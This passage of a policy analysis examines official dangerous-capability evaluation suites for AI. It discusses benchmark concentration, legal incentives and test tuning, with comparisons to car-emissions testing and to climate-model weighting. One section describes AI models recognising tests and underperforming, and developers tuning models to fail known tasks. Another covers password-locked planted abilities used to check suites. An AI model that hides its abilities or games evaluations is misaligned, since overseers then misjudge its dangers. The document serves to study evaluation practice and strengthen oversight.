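| Irregular | Unknown | Own private cyber tasks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leading developers | OpenAI has its own Codex software; others unknown | Own and published tests | Unknown | The developers themselves | Full access to their own AI models |

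The evaluators overlap most clearly in their framework, although the table confirms Inspect in only three of its eight rows. Their tasks still vary considerably, since AISI, METR and Irregular all have private collections. Elicitation varies too, but customary budgets and Inspect's default settings can make separate teams' work more alike than their reports suggest. The table's grader column is almost empty, so outsiders can't tell whether errors common to AI judges affect these organisations' results.

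Access terms can also limit what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR says it did not change its conclusions, and that the two had an informal understanding that the review concerned confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on nonpublic information. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Using different software would not remove such restrictions.

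The number of evaluators using Inspect would be a poor measure of how alike they are. METR and AISI both use Inspect but have different tasks. CAISI and the EU AI Office may use different frameworks, but they have hired the same organisation to write biology tests. In METR's comparison, changing the tasks generally changed scores more than changing the framework did, so sharing a test supplier may matter more than sharing software.

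## What an official suite does to the range of testing

Evaluators have begun to use the same software even though no law requires it. An official suite could make their work even more similar. It could draw money and staff away from other tests, give developers a legal reason to stop testing once they pass, reward them for tuning AI models to known tasks, and go out of date as threats change. No study appears to have measured any of these effects on dangerous-capability evaluations, so the evidence must come from other fields that rely on a common test.

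### Money and staff follow the official test

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between running the official suite and developing its own tests. If its customers need the official result, it will run that suite first. It then hires people who know the suite, and its other tests fall out of date. People entering the field train on the same suite, until few people remain who could design a different one.

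Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on a few tests without any regulator telling them to. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 26,691 papers in Papers With Code, a public catalogue. They sorted the papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and counted how often the papers on each task used each benchmark dataset.

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 when they use only one. In 2020 the median for a task was 0.60, after a correction for small samples. A task with ten datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset accounted for 64 of 100 uses and the other nine for four each. Allowing for each task's size and age, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.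 The trend was weaker for language tasks, where even its direction depended on the details of the analysis.

Researchers concentrate on a few sources of datasets even when alternatives exist. Across tasks, a median of 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for the task, but researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks a median of 57.8% of the time. Only about 7.5% of the papers on image generation used a dataset built for it. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to create more datasets may not be enough to diversify the ones researchers use. The same could be true of dangerous-capability evaluations.

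Some concentration is healthy, as the study also points out. Researchers have to use a benchmark many times to learn whether it measures anything worthwhile, and building some datasets takes money or private records that few institutions have. The study measured how concentrated the field was, but not whether concentration led researchers to wrong conclusions.

A government agency helped create the habit of relying on benchmarks. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They trace benchmarking to DARPA, an American military research agency which had for decades given leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. In 1985 one of its managers proposed a contest instead. Teams would run their speech-recognition software on recordings it had never processed, and the most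 accurate would win the grant. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. The next year it won decisively, and the common test settled a question that researchers had argued about for years.

Several approaches to machine learning then flourished side by side for about 25 years, all competing on benchmarks. The field narrowed only after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers learned that larger networks with more data kept scoring higher. The number of papers on deep learning, the method behind AlexNet, multiplied from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed flat.

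Koch and Peterson think benchmarks contributed to the narrowing, because the safest way to publish was to improve the current best method slightly. But graphics chips, huge datasets and technology companies' money also favoured the same method. A common test can evidently coexist with a variety of methods for decades, but it narrows a field when something else gives one approach a lasting advantage.

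Researchers also came to measure fewer things. Machine-learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how efficiently a method learned. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. An official danger score could likewise lead evaluators to stop measuring other things, such as how much elicitation an AI model needed before it succeeded.

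### When a pass becomes a defence

If a regulator accepts a pass on the official suite as proof of compliance, a developer that has passed gains no legal benefit from a second test that agrees with the first. If the second test finds a danger, the developer has to delay the release, add safeguards or one day explain to a court why it did neither. Its lawyers may well advise against running the second test, and an outside evaluator that depends on developers for work will find few buyers for such a test.

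This argument rests mostly on incentives, but European car manufacturers faced similar ones. The EU used official laboratory figures to judge whether they met their carbon dioxide targets, and gave no credit for figures more realistic than the rules required. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz et al., 2019), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), points out that this penalised manufacturers with realistic figures, because their competitors could meet the same targets at lower cost with unrealistic ones.

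The best reply is that passing an official suite seldom removes every reason to test further. Following the EU's Code of Practice is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the Code requires open-ended testing in addition to any fixed tasks. In American negligence law, a company that obeyed a regulation can usually still be liable if a reasonable company would have done more. Developers also have commercial reasons to find a danger before their customers do. They therefore have some reason to keep looking if the suite is only a minimum, but would lose much of it if passing gave them immunity.

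### Tuning to a known test

Developers usually want high scores, but they may want low ones on dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer could train its AI model to refuse or fail the kinds of questions in the official suite, while leaving it able to help with the same attacks when someone describes them differently. Every evaluator that ran the suite would then get the same falsely reassuring result.

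Europe's old laboratory test for cars, the New European Driving Cycle, provides a long record of what tuning can do. Cars ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators last amended the test in the 1990s, and in 2009 the EU attached binding emission limits to it, with penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them.

Tietge and colleagues compared the official figures with road data on about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. The sources included company fuel cards, magazine test drives and drivers' own fuel logs. In 2001, cars emitted on average 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and in 2017 they emitted 39% more. The table shows a narrower series, which applies the gap in German drivers' logs to the official EU average for new cars.

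| Year | Official emissions (g/km) | Estimated road emissions (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% over the period and road emissions by about 10%. The gap between them grew by roughly one percentage point a year until 2007, then by three a year until 2015. The test had hardly changed, but more depended on the results. The gap stopped growing once manufacturers had met their 2015 target, possibly because they were under less pressure, had run out of loopholes, or were launching fewer new cars while they waited for a new test.

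Manufacturers had several ways to lower the official figure. The laboratory simulates air and rolling resistance using numbers that the manufacturer supplies, and independent organisations measured higher resistance than manufacturers had submitted. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to these numbers. Another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure, though the two estimates may overlap. Air conditioning stayed off during the test. The gap tended to jump when a redesigned car went on sale, which suggests that engineers designed cars with the test in mind.

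AI benchmarks also have standard conditions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* describes an experiment that put 401 questions from two benchmarks on bias and safety to ChatGPT. Each question was asked three times through the website and three times through the API, both with and without web search. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. In some conditions, repeated runs gave inconsistent answers to as many as 21% of the questions. Neither benchmark measures dangerous capabilities, but a suite that specified one access method, one run and no web search would hide this kind of variation from everyone who used it.

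The strongest reply to worries about tuning also comes from machine learning. Researchers put their test data on the internet, although statisticians had advised them to lock it away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". But those researchers mostly wanted methods that would be useful outside the test. A developer that only needs a low danger score has less reason to care whether the score reflects how its model behaves elsewhere.

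Keeping the tasks secret would make tuning harder, and bank regulators have long argued over whether such secrecy is worth its drawbacks. Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The results help to set how much capital each bank must hold. In 2019 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish more about the formulas behind its estimates, but not every detail. It warned that full disclosure could let banks rearrange their holdings to get a better result without becoming safer. It also warned that banks might copy the official formulas into their own risk calculations, creating a "model monoculture" that overlooked risks specific to each bank.

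Banks objected that they could not plan around secret formulas or check them for mistakes. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its formulas and scenarios and invite comments on them. The 2019 warning predicted how banks would behave but did not show that their calculations had converged. Fuller disclosure would let researchers test the prediction by comparing the banks' own calculations before and after.

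### AI models can react to a test

Climate scientists can tune a climate model to match known observations, but the model can't detect that it is part of a comparison and change its behaviour. An AI model can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible story or an artificial set of files, and may behave differently as a result.

If an AI model underperformed whenever it recognised a test, evaluators who shared no software or tasks could still all underestimate its abilities if it recognised all their tests. An official suite might be especially easy to recognise, because training data would contain more discussion of it. Keeping the tasks secret would remove that clue, but the model could still recognise the test from its setting.

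### Threats change faster than tests

Once an authority adopts a suite, developers and evaluators build their procedures around it. Changing the suite then takes consultation, costs its users money and makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Each of these is a legitimate reason to wait, but the threats keep changing in the meantime.

The ICCT first reported the growing gap in car emissions in 2012, when its data showed a rise from 7% to 21% between 2001 and 2010. The replacement test, the WLTP, took effect for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It has worked fairly well. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT researchers expected it to roughly halve the gap, although one of them, Peter Mock, warned that it contained new loopholes.

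New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, so their official emissions figures can be checked against real driving. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, analysed meter data from about 8 million cars. Cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18% more than the official figure in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. The European Commission put the gap for cars registered in 2021 at 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

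A rise of one percentage point would be weak evidence by itself, especially as the meter data covered only 13% of the combustion cars registered in 2023. But German drivers' logs show a similar upward trend, though with a smaller gap of 11% to 12%. The gap therefore seems to be growing under the new test as it did under the old one, but much more slowly.

It has done far worse with plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or fuel. The official calculation assumes that people drive on electricity much more than they do. In 2023 these cars emitted about five times their official figure. Díaz and colleagues estimate that, because of such gaps, average emissions on the road from all new cars fell by only 15% between 2018 and 2023, compared with 28% in the official figures. Excluding zero-emission cars, average emissions on the road fell by 1%.

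Plug-in hybrids show how a new technology can undermine an assumption that few people had reason to question when the test was written. Something similar happened in AI evaluation with assumptions about computing budgets. Before November 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results of cyber tests, so a suite that fixed the usual budget that summer would have seemed sensible. By winter, it would have begun to understate what the best AI models could do.

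Official tests don't have to be this slow. American regulators periodically update the factors they use to correct laboratory figures for real driving when they assess new fuel-economy rules, as ICCT (2017) describes. The European Commission notes that national authorities in Europe must now verify official figures by testing cars already on the road. Inspect's developers update it often. Private tests with no public funding also go out of date. But frequent revision can make changes in results harder to explain. After METR changed its tasks and framework together, it needed further experiments to work out why its estimates had moved.

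### When uniform guidance helps

Losing variety is not always harmful. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to work out when it is harmful among scientists who take advice from AI tools. An official suite also gives everyone the same recommendation, so the results offer some guidance here, but only by analogy.

Each simulated community has 100 research teams that face the same 20 yes-or-no choices about how to work. The value of each choice depends on several of the others. A team has the expertise to explore 5, 10 or 15 of the choices by itself. In each round, it copies its most successful contact, tries a change of its own, or asks the AI tool. The tool covers ten of the choices and recommends whatever the community's most successful team is currently doing on them. A team accepts advice only if its own results improve,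 so bad advice only wastes a round.

The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities that had no AI tool. They measured variety by counting the choices on which two teams differed, averaging that count over all pairs of teams, and adding up the averages over the run. Uniform advice reduced variety by 25% on average.

Whether this did any damage depended mainly on how closely the ten choices the tool covered were linked to the other ten. When the link was weak, low or moderate use of the tool improved final results. When it was strong, the tool helped little or not at all, and heavy use made results worse. What worked for the most successful team often didn't suit a team that had made different choices elsewhere, and asking for advice took up rounds the team could have spent exploring.

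The tool posed the greatest risk to skilled communities. Communities whose teams could explore only 5 choices on their own kept a small benefit to the end. Those whose teams could explore 15 still got a fast start, but they often finished behind communities without the tool because everyone settled too early on a decent solution. Recommending a random choice from the top tenth of teams preserved the benefits in separable problems but did not help in closely linked ones. Advice tailored to each team's other choices helped much more widely.

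For AI evaluation, this suggests standardising the parts that work the same way regardless of the rest of the evaluation. Software that isolates an agent and records its actions may be one such part. Tasks and elicitation depend more on the threat scenario. For instance, a computing budget that is ample for written questions could be too small for an agent attempting a long cyber attack.

The simulation probably understates the risk in one respect, because its teams learn immediately whether a change has helped. Evaluators usually don't, since a report looks just as clean when they miss a danger as when there is none, so they could keep using a poor method for years. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that unsuitable advice is likely to harm real scientists far more than it harms their simulated teams.

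### The case for common suites

A common suite lets outsiders compare AI models. If two developers each write their own biology test, a difference in scores could come from the AI models or from the tests. If both use the same tasks, tools and computing budget, the difference is much more likely to come from the AI models. A regulator that wants to know whether the newest AI model is more dangerous than the last one needs this consistency.

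An official suite also makes it harder for developers to shop for a lenient test. When developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator with a reputation for finding problems may lose business to one without that reputation. In 2023, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* listed "races to the bottom" among the field's problems, along with a limited diversity of evaluators and poor allocation of effort. It proposed that developers and outside evaluators coordinate through an international body. Such coordination could widen the range of testing, because evaluators who know that four others are already writing similar virology questions can work on something else.

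Common suites matter most for small evaluators. Koch and colleagues note that shared benchmarks make it easier to take part, because wealthy institutions pay to create them. A university group could run an official suite that it could never afford to build. Testing would then involve more organisations that are institutionally independent of developers, even as their methods became more alike. Having many users also helps expose the suite's faults sooner.

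An official suite can also raise the quality of testing, and the gain may outweigh the loss of independence. Take the earlier example of five suites that each miss 20% of real dangers and share a blind spot covering 10%. Suppose five small evaluators instead use their own tests, each of which misses 60% of dangers, independently of the others. If all five examine the same AI model, they will all miss a given danger 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵), slightly less often than the five suites with the shared blind spot. But if the developer hires only one of them, that evaluator will miss 60% of dangers, whereas any one of the five suites would miss 20%. Independent methods help only when several evaluators test the same AI model, and at present many AI models may get one outside evaluation or none.

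Climate science uses common tests without requiring common methods. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project fixes the experiments and the output format but lets each centre write its own code. Many centres borrowed code anyway, so this freedom allows variety but does not guarantee it.

An AI authority could easily copy this arrangement wrongly by prescribing the tasks and letting evaluators choose their software. In the climate project, the experiment defines a question and the climate model is the means of answering it. For an AI evaluator, the question would be something like "can this AI model help a novice to make a virus?", and the tasks are part of the means of answering it. Prescribing them would determine much of what evaluators can find. METR's comparison of old and new tasks in two frameworks also supports this. A closer copy would prescribe the threat scenario, the version of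 the AI model and the form of the report, and leave evaluators to choose their own tasks and elicitation.

### What endorsement adds

Evaluators would converge somewhat whatever governments did, so official endorsement does not explain all the similarity among them. Machine-learning researchers concentrated on a few datasets with no official list to follow, and Apollo Research and METR chose to move to Inspect. But a government institute built Inspect, so its spread does not show what evaluators would have done without official involvement.

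The history of benchmarking suggests that a government can lose control of a testing practice it started. DARPA's contests spread to academic conferences that ran them without the agency, and companies eventually became the main sponsors. In the deep-learning era, a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". Withdrawing official endorsement of a test might therefore do little to restore variety once a field has organised itself around it.

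Car emissions offer better evidence of cause, because the same test was in use before and after the EU attached penalties to it. The gap between official and real-world emissions was already growing before the penalties, and it grew about three times as fast afterwards. There was no comparison group, and cars changed in other ways over those years. Still, Tietge and colleagues report that new technology explains a smaller part of the gap, and that manufacturers' use of loopholes explains most of its growth. The penalties seem to have mattered more than the test's official status.

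Publishing free software is a mild form of endorsement, because evaluators who adopted Inspect can leave it if something better appears, just as METR left its own framework for Inspect. They could not easily leave a suite whose results were the only ones a regulator accepted. Legal endorsement would therefore probably do more to keep evaluators using a suite after it had begun to miss problems than to persuade them to adopt it in the first place. Researchers can test this directly only after a government makes a suite compulsory, by checking whether evaluators who must run it drop more of their other tests than evaluators who chose a suite freely.

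## Weighting results by performance and independence

When several evaluators test the same AI model and reach different results, someone has to decide how much each result should count. Climate scientists handle a similar problem with a formula that gives a climate model more weight if it has matched past observations and less if it nearly duplicates another. AI evaluators could use the part about duplicates almost unchanged, provided they can measure how alike two suites are. The part about accuracy is harder to adapt, because they have nothing like the temperature record to check their results against. Even with good weights, an average is often the wrong way to combine findings about danger.

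### The formula term by term

Most studies count every climate model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argue that this rests on false assumptions, including that climate models are independent and equally plausible. They propose giving climate model i this weight:

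w_i = exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) ÷ (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

They then scale the weights to add up to one. In the formula, exp(−x) equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks towards zero as x grows.

The numerator is the performance weighting. D_i is the distance between climate model i's output and observations, and σ_D sets how quickly weight falls with that distance. A perfect climate model would score 1, one at a distance of σ_D scores 0.37, and one at 2σ_D scores 0.02. *Weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner, 2021) gives the example of a simulation of Westeros, the continent in *Game of Thrones*, whose climate would be so far from Earth's that the simulation's weight would be practically zero.

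The denominator is the independence weighting, which is roughly the number of times the ensemble contains the same climate model. The 1 stands for climate model i itself. Every other climate model j adds a number between 0 and 1 that depends on S_ij, the distance between the two models' outputs. An exact copy adds 1, which makes the denominator 2 and halves the weight of each copy. A distant climate model adds almost nothing. Unlike a rule of one vote per family, the formula doesn't need a sharp cutoff between related and unrelated models.

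A small σ_D puts nearly all the weight on a few climate models, and a large one brings back model democracy. Both extremes of σ_S, however, lead to equal weights, as Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, because no two climate models count as similar if σ_S is tiny and all of them do if it is huge. Brunner and colleagues therefore set σ_S using repeat runs of the same climate model, which should count as copies.

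Suppose three AI evaluation suites are equally accurate, so the numerator is the same for each and cancels out. Suites A and B are near-duplicates, 0.2σ_S apart, and C is 2σ_S from both.

| Suite | Denominator | Weight before scaling | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + exp(−0.04) + exp(−4) = 1.979 | 0.505 | 0.256 |
| B | 1 + exp(−0.04) + exp(−4) = 1.979 | 0.505 | 0.256 |
| C | 1 + exp(−4) + exp(−4) = 1.037 | 0.965 | 0.488 |

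A and B together get about half the weight, almost as if they were one suite. This weighting makes better use of the existing variety among the suites but can't add to it, and the gain in information is small. If the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and C's errors are independent of both, the effective number of suites rises from about 1.9 with equal weights to about 2.1 with these weights.

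Accuracy can easily outweigh independence. If A and B are 0.5σ_D from the truth and C is σ_D from it, C's share drops from 49% to 31%. Halving σ_D to make the weighting stricter then cuts C's share to below 5%, so A and B, which are nearly identical, determine almost all of the result.

The distance D also has to measure something relevant to the question. Knutti and colleagues tried their formula on September Arctic sea ice. Some climate models simulated almost no ice in the present, while others simulated more ice in 2100 than scientists observed at the time of the study. Knutti's team judged the models on ice extent and its trend between 1980 and 2013, and on regional temperatures. The weighted result suggested a nearly ice-free September by 2100 under moderate emissions, whereas the unweighted range was too wide to show whether this was likely. A climate model with a high weight for sea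 ice could have a low one for rainfall. Likewise, a suite that is good at detecting cyber capabilities shouldn't automatically get a high weight in biology.

### What weighting did to the CMIP6 projections

Brunner and colleagues applied an updated version of the formula to 33 CMIP6 climate models. They judged performance on maps of temperature and air pressure from 1980 to 2014, including the warming trend. The trend was the best single predictor of future warming, but it varied a lot by chance between runs of the same climate model, so they gave it only half the weight.

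The table shows their averages and "likely" ranges (the middle 66% of the distribution). The first two rows give warming by 2081–2100 compared with 1995–2014. The third row gives the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year.

| Quantity | Unweighted average | Unweighted range | Weighted average | Weighted range | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
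| Warming, very high emissions | 4.1°C | About 1.7°C wide | 3.7°C | 3.1–4.6°C | −13% |
| Warming, low emissions | 1.1°C | About 0.9°C wide | 1.0°C | 0.7–1.4°C | −24% |
| Transient climate response | About 2°C | 1.6–2.6°C | 1.9°C | 1.6–2.1°C | −46% |

The warming figures come from the published paper by Brunner and colleagues, and the two approximate widths are calculated from its percentages. The transient climate response comes from their April 2020 draft.

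Weighting lowered the projections because several of the climate models that project the most warming had matched past climate poorly. In the draft, Brunner and colleagues found that weighting lowered the upper end of the warming range but hardly changed the lower end. Canada's highly sensitive CanESM5, which had full weight under the rule of one vote per family, received less than a tenth of the weight it would have had if all models counted equally.

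For most climate models, accounting for independence changed the weight by less than half. The main exceptions were the two Japanese MIROC models, whose outputs are unlike those of the other models. MIROC6's weight more than doubled, from below average to above average.

Brunner and colleagues also tested the independence weighting by entering one run of a climate model as if it were a separate model. When they did this with MIROC6, its weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed, as intended. When they copied a German model with many relatives, its weight fell by only about a fifth. Several of its relatives also lost some weight, as did a Japanese model with no obvious shared components. The independence weighting can pick up similarities that a list of shared code would miss, but it may also reduce the weight of a source that isn't copied from any other.

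### When weighting makes a result worse

Choosing sources only for their past performance can be risky. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Herger and colleagues, who selected small groups of climate models from a larger ensemble. When they chose by performance alone, the group's average could be less accurate than that of a group chosen at random, probably because the best-performing models are often related and have similar errors.

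Herger and colleagues also got different groups of climate models depending on the variable, the statistic and even the set of observations they used. Choosing models for their average temperatures between 1956 and 2013 worked well in tests on the rest of this century. Choosing them for their temperature trends improved the match to the past, but this did not carry over to the future. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by weighting suites by how well they detect old abilities that have little to do with new ones.

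Performance weighting can also improve the average while giving a worse estimate of the variance, as Haughton and colleagues found in *Weighting climate model ensembles for mean and variance estimates* (2015). This matters for AI safety because decisions about danger often depend on how bad things could plausibly be, and the average gives little information about that.

*Risks of model weighting in multimodel climate projections*, by Weigel and colleagues (2010), warns against relying on a few climate models. Knutti and colleagues reply that this is a serious problem only when there are few climate models, or when a few get most of the weight for reasons unrelated to the question. In a large ensemble, weights based on irrelevant criteria are effectively random and shouldn't change the result much.

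Their reply offers AI evaluators little reassurance, because an AI model rarely gets as many as three outside evaluations. Suppose three suites are equally accurate and fully independent, but a poor check of their accuracy leads evaluators to weight them 80%, 10% and 10%. The weighted average carries about as much information as 1.5 independent suites, half as much as with equal weights. Knutti and colleagues recommend publishing the unweighted result next to the weighted one, which would at least let outsiders see how much the weights change the result.

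### Letting a climate model play the truth

Climate scientists can't yet check a projection for 2100 against observations, so they use a model-as-truth test, also called a perfect model test. They remove one climate model from the ensemble and treat its output as the real world. They weight the remaining models by how well they match the removed model's simulated past, then compare the weighted projection with that model's simulated future. They repeat this with each climate model in turn.

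Brunner and colleagues tested the weighting by treating climate models from the previous round, CMIP5, as the truth. Weighting made the projections about 17% more skilful on average, but it made some worse. The largest loss came when they treated an older Canadian climate model, CanESM2, as the truth. The unweighted CMIP6 average already happened to be close to CanESM2, and weighting moved the projection away from it.

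The test also helps to choose σ_D. If the weighting is too strict, the projected range becomes so narrow that the "truth" often falls outside it. Knutti and colleagues wanted their 5–95% range to contain the truth in about 90% of cases, and the strictest σ_D that achieved this was 0.37. But some climate models had near-copies left in the ensemble, which made them unrealistically easy to predict. With only one climate model per institution, the test indicated a σ_D of 0.57, and the projected ranges became about 20% wider.

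Removing copies does not correct errors that all the models share. Such errors can also go unnoticed when a weighting is tested by treating one climate model as the truth and checking how well the others predict its future. If every model leaves out some process that speeds up warming, the model treated as the truth leaves it out too. The others then predict its future accurately and the weighting passes the test, although all of them are wrong about the real climate. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

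The same would happen with AI evaluations. In the earlier example, five suites all missed the same 10% of dangers. If someone treated one suite's results as the truth and used the other four to predict them, the test would never expose the blind spot, because the reference suite has it too. High scores would show that the suites predict one another's results, which near-duplicates do best.

### What could stand in for observations

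Calculating D for an AI evaluation suite would require AI models whose dangerous abilities are already known. One way to get such a model is to train it to solve a certain kind of problem only when the prompt contains a secret password. The developers then give evaluators the model but not the password, along with similar models that lack the ability. Because the developers know which models have the ability, they can count both missed abilities and false alarms.

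However, a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Fine-tuning that unlocks a password-protected skill might not work on an AI model that conceals a skill without having been deliberately trained to, and clumsy planting could leave clues. Developers can also plant only the dangers they think of, so if they and the evaluators overlook the same kind of attack, no test model will contain it. For safety, developers would probably plant harmless stand-ins, which may not resemble the real danger.

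If a suite misses 4 of 20 planted abilities, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so weights based on so few cases would mostly reflect luck. A suite that misses 18 of 20 clearly has a problem, though. Planted abilities are therefore better suited to screening out very poor suites than to ranking decent ones.

Trials with human participants measure what people can do with an AI model's help more directly than suites do, but they are slow and each covers only a few tasks. Even the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success, so a suite with different results might be right. Developers may also release better AI models before a trial finishes, so its result can help check how well suites performed in the past but is of little use for checking how well they perform now.

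Abilities that people discover after release are the most realistic check on an evaluation, because nobody designed them as a test. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored much higher at exploiting software flaws once another project had given it better tools. But such discoveries may come too late to prevent harm, and attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret. Judging the original evaluators by a later result can also be unfair if it depended on tools that did not exist when they ran their tests.

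Relying on discoveries alone would also distort the weights. Discoveries reveal dangers that a suite missed, but they almost never prove that an AI model lacks an ability. A useless suite that declared every model dangerous would have no recorded misses and would get the highest possible weight. To count false alarms, an authority would need another source of cases, such as planted abilities with matching controls.

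### Why an average understates danger

Averaging works well for climate models when some are too warm and others too cool, because the errors partly cancel. Dangerous-capability evaluations tend to underestimate what an AI model can do, because weak elicitation makes it look less capable than it is and few mistakes make it look more capable. If each result is a lower bound on the AI model's capability, the best estimate must be at least as high as the highest result, so averaging the results usually gives too low an estimate.

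AISI found time horizons on cyber tasks of 2 hours with a small computing budget and 14 hours with a large one. Averaging them would give 8 hours, well below what the best AI models achieved.

Researchers sometimes defend averaging on the grounds that an average is more accurate than the typical source. Manski (2026), in *Coping with inductive risk when theories are underdetermined*, notes that for common measures of error this follows from algebra alone. Suppose the true value is 10 and three evaluators report 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, with a squared error of 36, which is lower than the evaluators' average squared error of about 39. Yet all three reports were too low, and the highest, with a squared error of 16, was much closer to the true value than the average was.

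Averaging has the same problem with suites A, B and C when only C finds that an AI model can write working attack code. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the equally weighted average is 0.33 and the independence-weighted average is 0.49. Independence weighting moves the result in the right direction, but if the code works, the model has the ability, and a score of 0.49 doesn't reflect that.

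The weight given to C's result should depend on how often C raises false alarms. Suppose one AI model in ten has the ability, and each suite misses it 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the suites are independent and only C detects the ability, there is a 27% chance that the model has it. If B merely repeats A, B's result adds no information, and the chance is 64%.

Now suppose C's team reruns the code and inspects the record, a check that catches 99% of false alarms and never rejects a real success. If the result passes, the chance rises to 97% even if A and B are independent. One demonstration can therefore outweigh many failures, mainly because people can verify a success in a way they can't verify a failure. Without that check, a success can be weaker evidence than it looks.

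### Taking the highest credible result

An alternative to averaging is to accept the highest credible result. This works well for abilities that a model has demonstrated. It also removes the advantage of commissioning many similar tests, since five reports that find no danger can't outweigh one verified finding of danger.

It matters which results count as credible, though. If each suite raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five suites and 64% with twenty. A developer could face needless delay only because more people had tested its AI model, and would have a reason to allow fewer tests. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol counted cheating as success, so it would also have been a mistake to accept that figure without checking how METR had produced it.

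Uncertain measurements need different treatment from demonstrations. If five teams run equally good trials of how much an AI model helps novices, and chance pushes some results up and others down, the highest result will on average exceed the true value by more than one standard error. A weighted average is then a reasonable summary, provided the teams' errors fall on both sides of the truth. An authority therefore can't use one rule for all evaluations. It first has to determine whether a result shows something the AI model did or estimates a quantity from noisy data.

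### Keeping every credible result in view

The economist Manski questions the need to combine results into one number. He works on "partial identification", the study of what data can establish when they leave several answers open. He argues that climate scientists should stop merging credible climate models into a single projection, because nobody has shown that a good match to the past guarantees accurate predictions. Instead, he thinks policymakers should treat each credible model as possibly correct and look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them.

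This position is more cautious than that of Knutti and colleagues, who think weighting is very likely better than equal treatment where there are obvious criteria for judging performance. AI evaluation seems closer to the situation Manski describes, since there are few agreed facts for judging the suites. But someone must still decide which results are credible enough to keep, and a very permissive standard would leave a range too wide to be useful.

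Manski starts with what the data show under the weakest assumptions. In AI testing, this helps with refusals, which some evaluators count as failures. Suppose an AI model is given 100 tasks, completes 20, fails 50 and refuses 30. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 20%. Leaving them out gives 29%, but assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. With no assumption about the refused tasks, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. It could be higher if weak elicitation caused some of the 50 failures.

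Combining several ranges can produce a narrower one. In Manski's example, three doctors' records imply survival rates of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for a treatment. If the true rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50% and 60%. The bottom of the overlap is the highest of the three lower limits. Accepting the highest demonstrated ability uses the same rule, so both approaches give the same minimum for what an AI model can do. They differ on the maximum, because keeping the full range allows for abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

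A duplicate range does not change the overlap, and there is no need to estimate S. But if one range rests on a false assumption, the overlap may look precise and still exclude the true value. A clean result from a weak suite should therefore lower the upper limit only if the evaluators can justify their elicitation.

Manski compares two rules for making decisions when the result is a range. The "maximin" rule picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. The "minimax regret" rule picks the option that, at worst, could fall least far short of what would have been the best choice. Minimax regret takes false alarms into account, because holding back a harmless AI model means losing its benefits.

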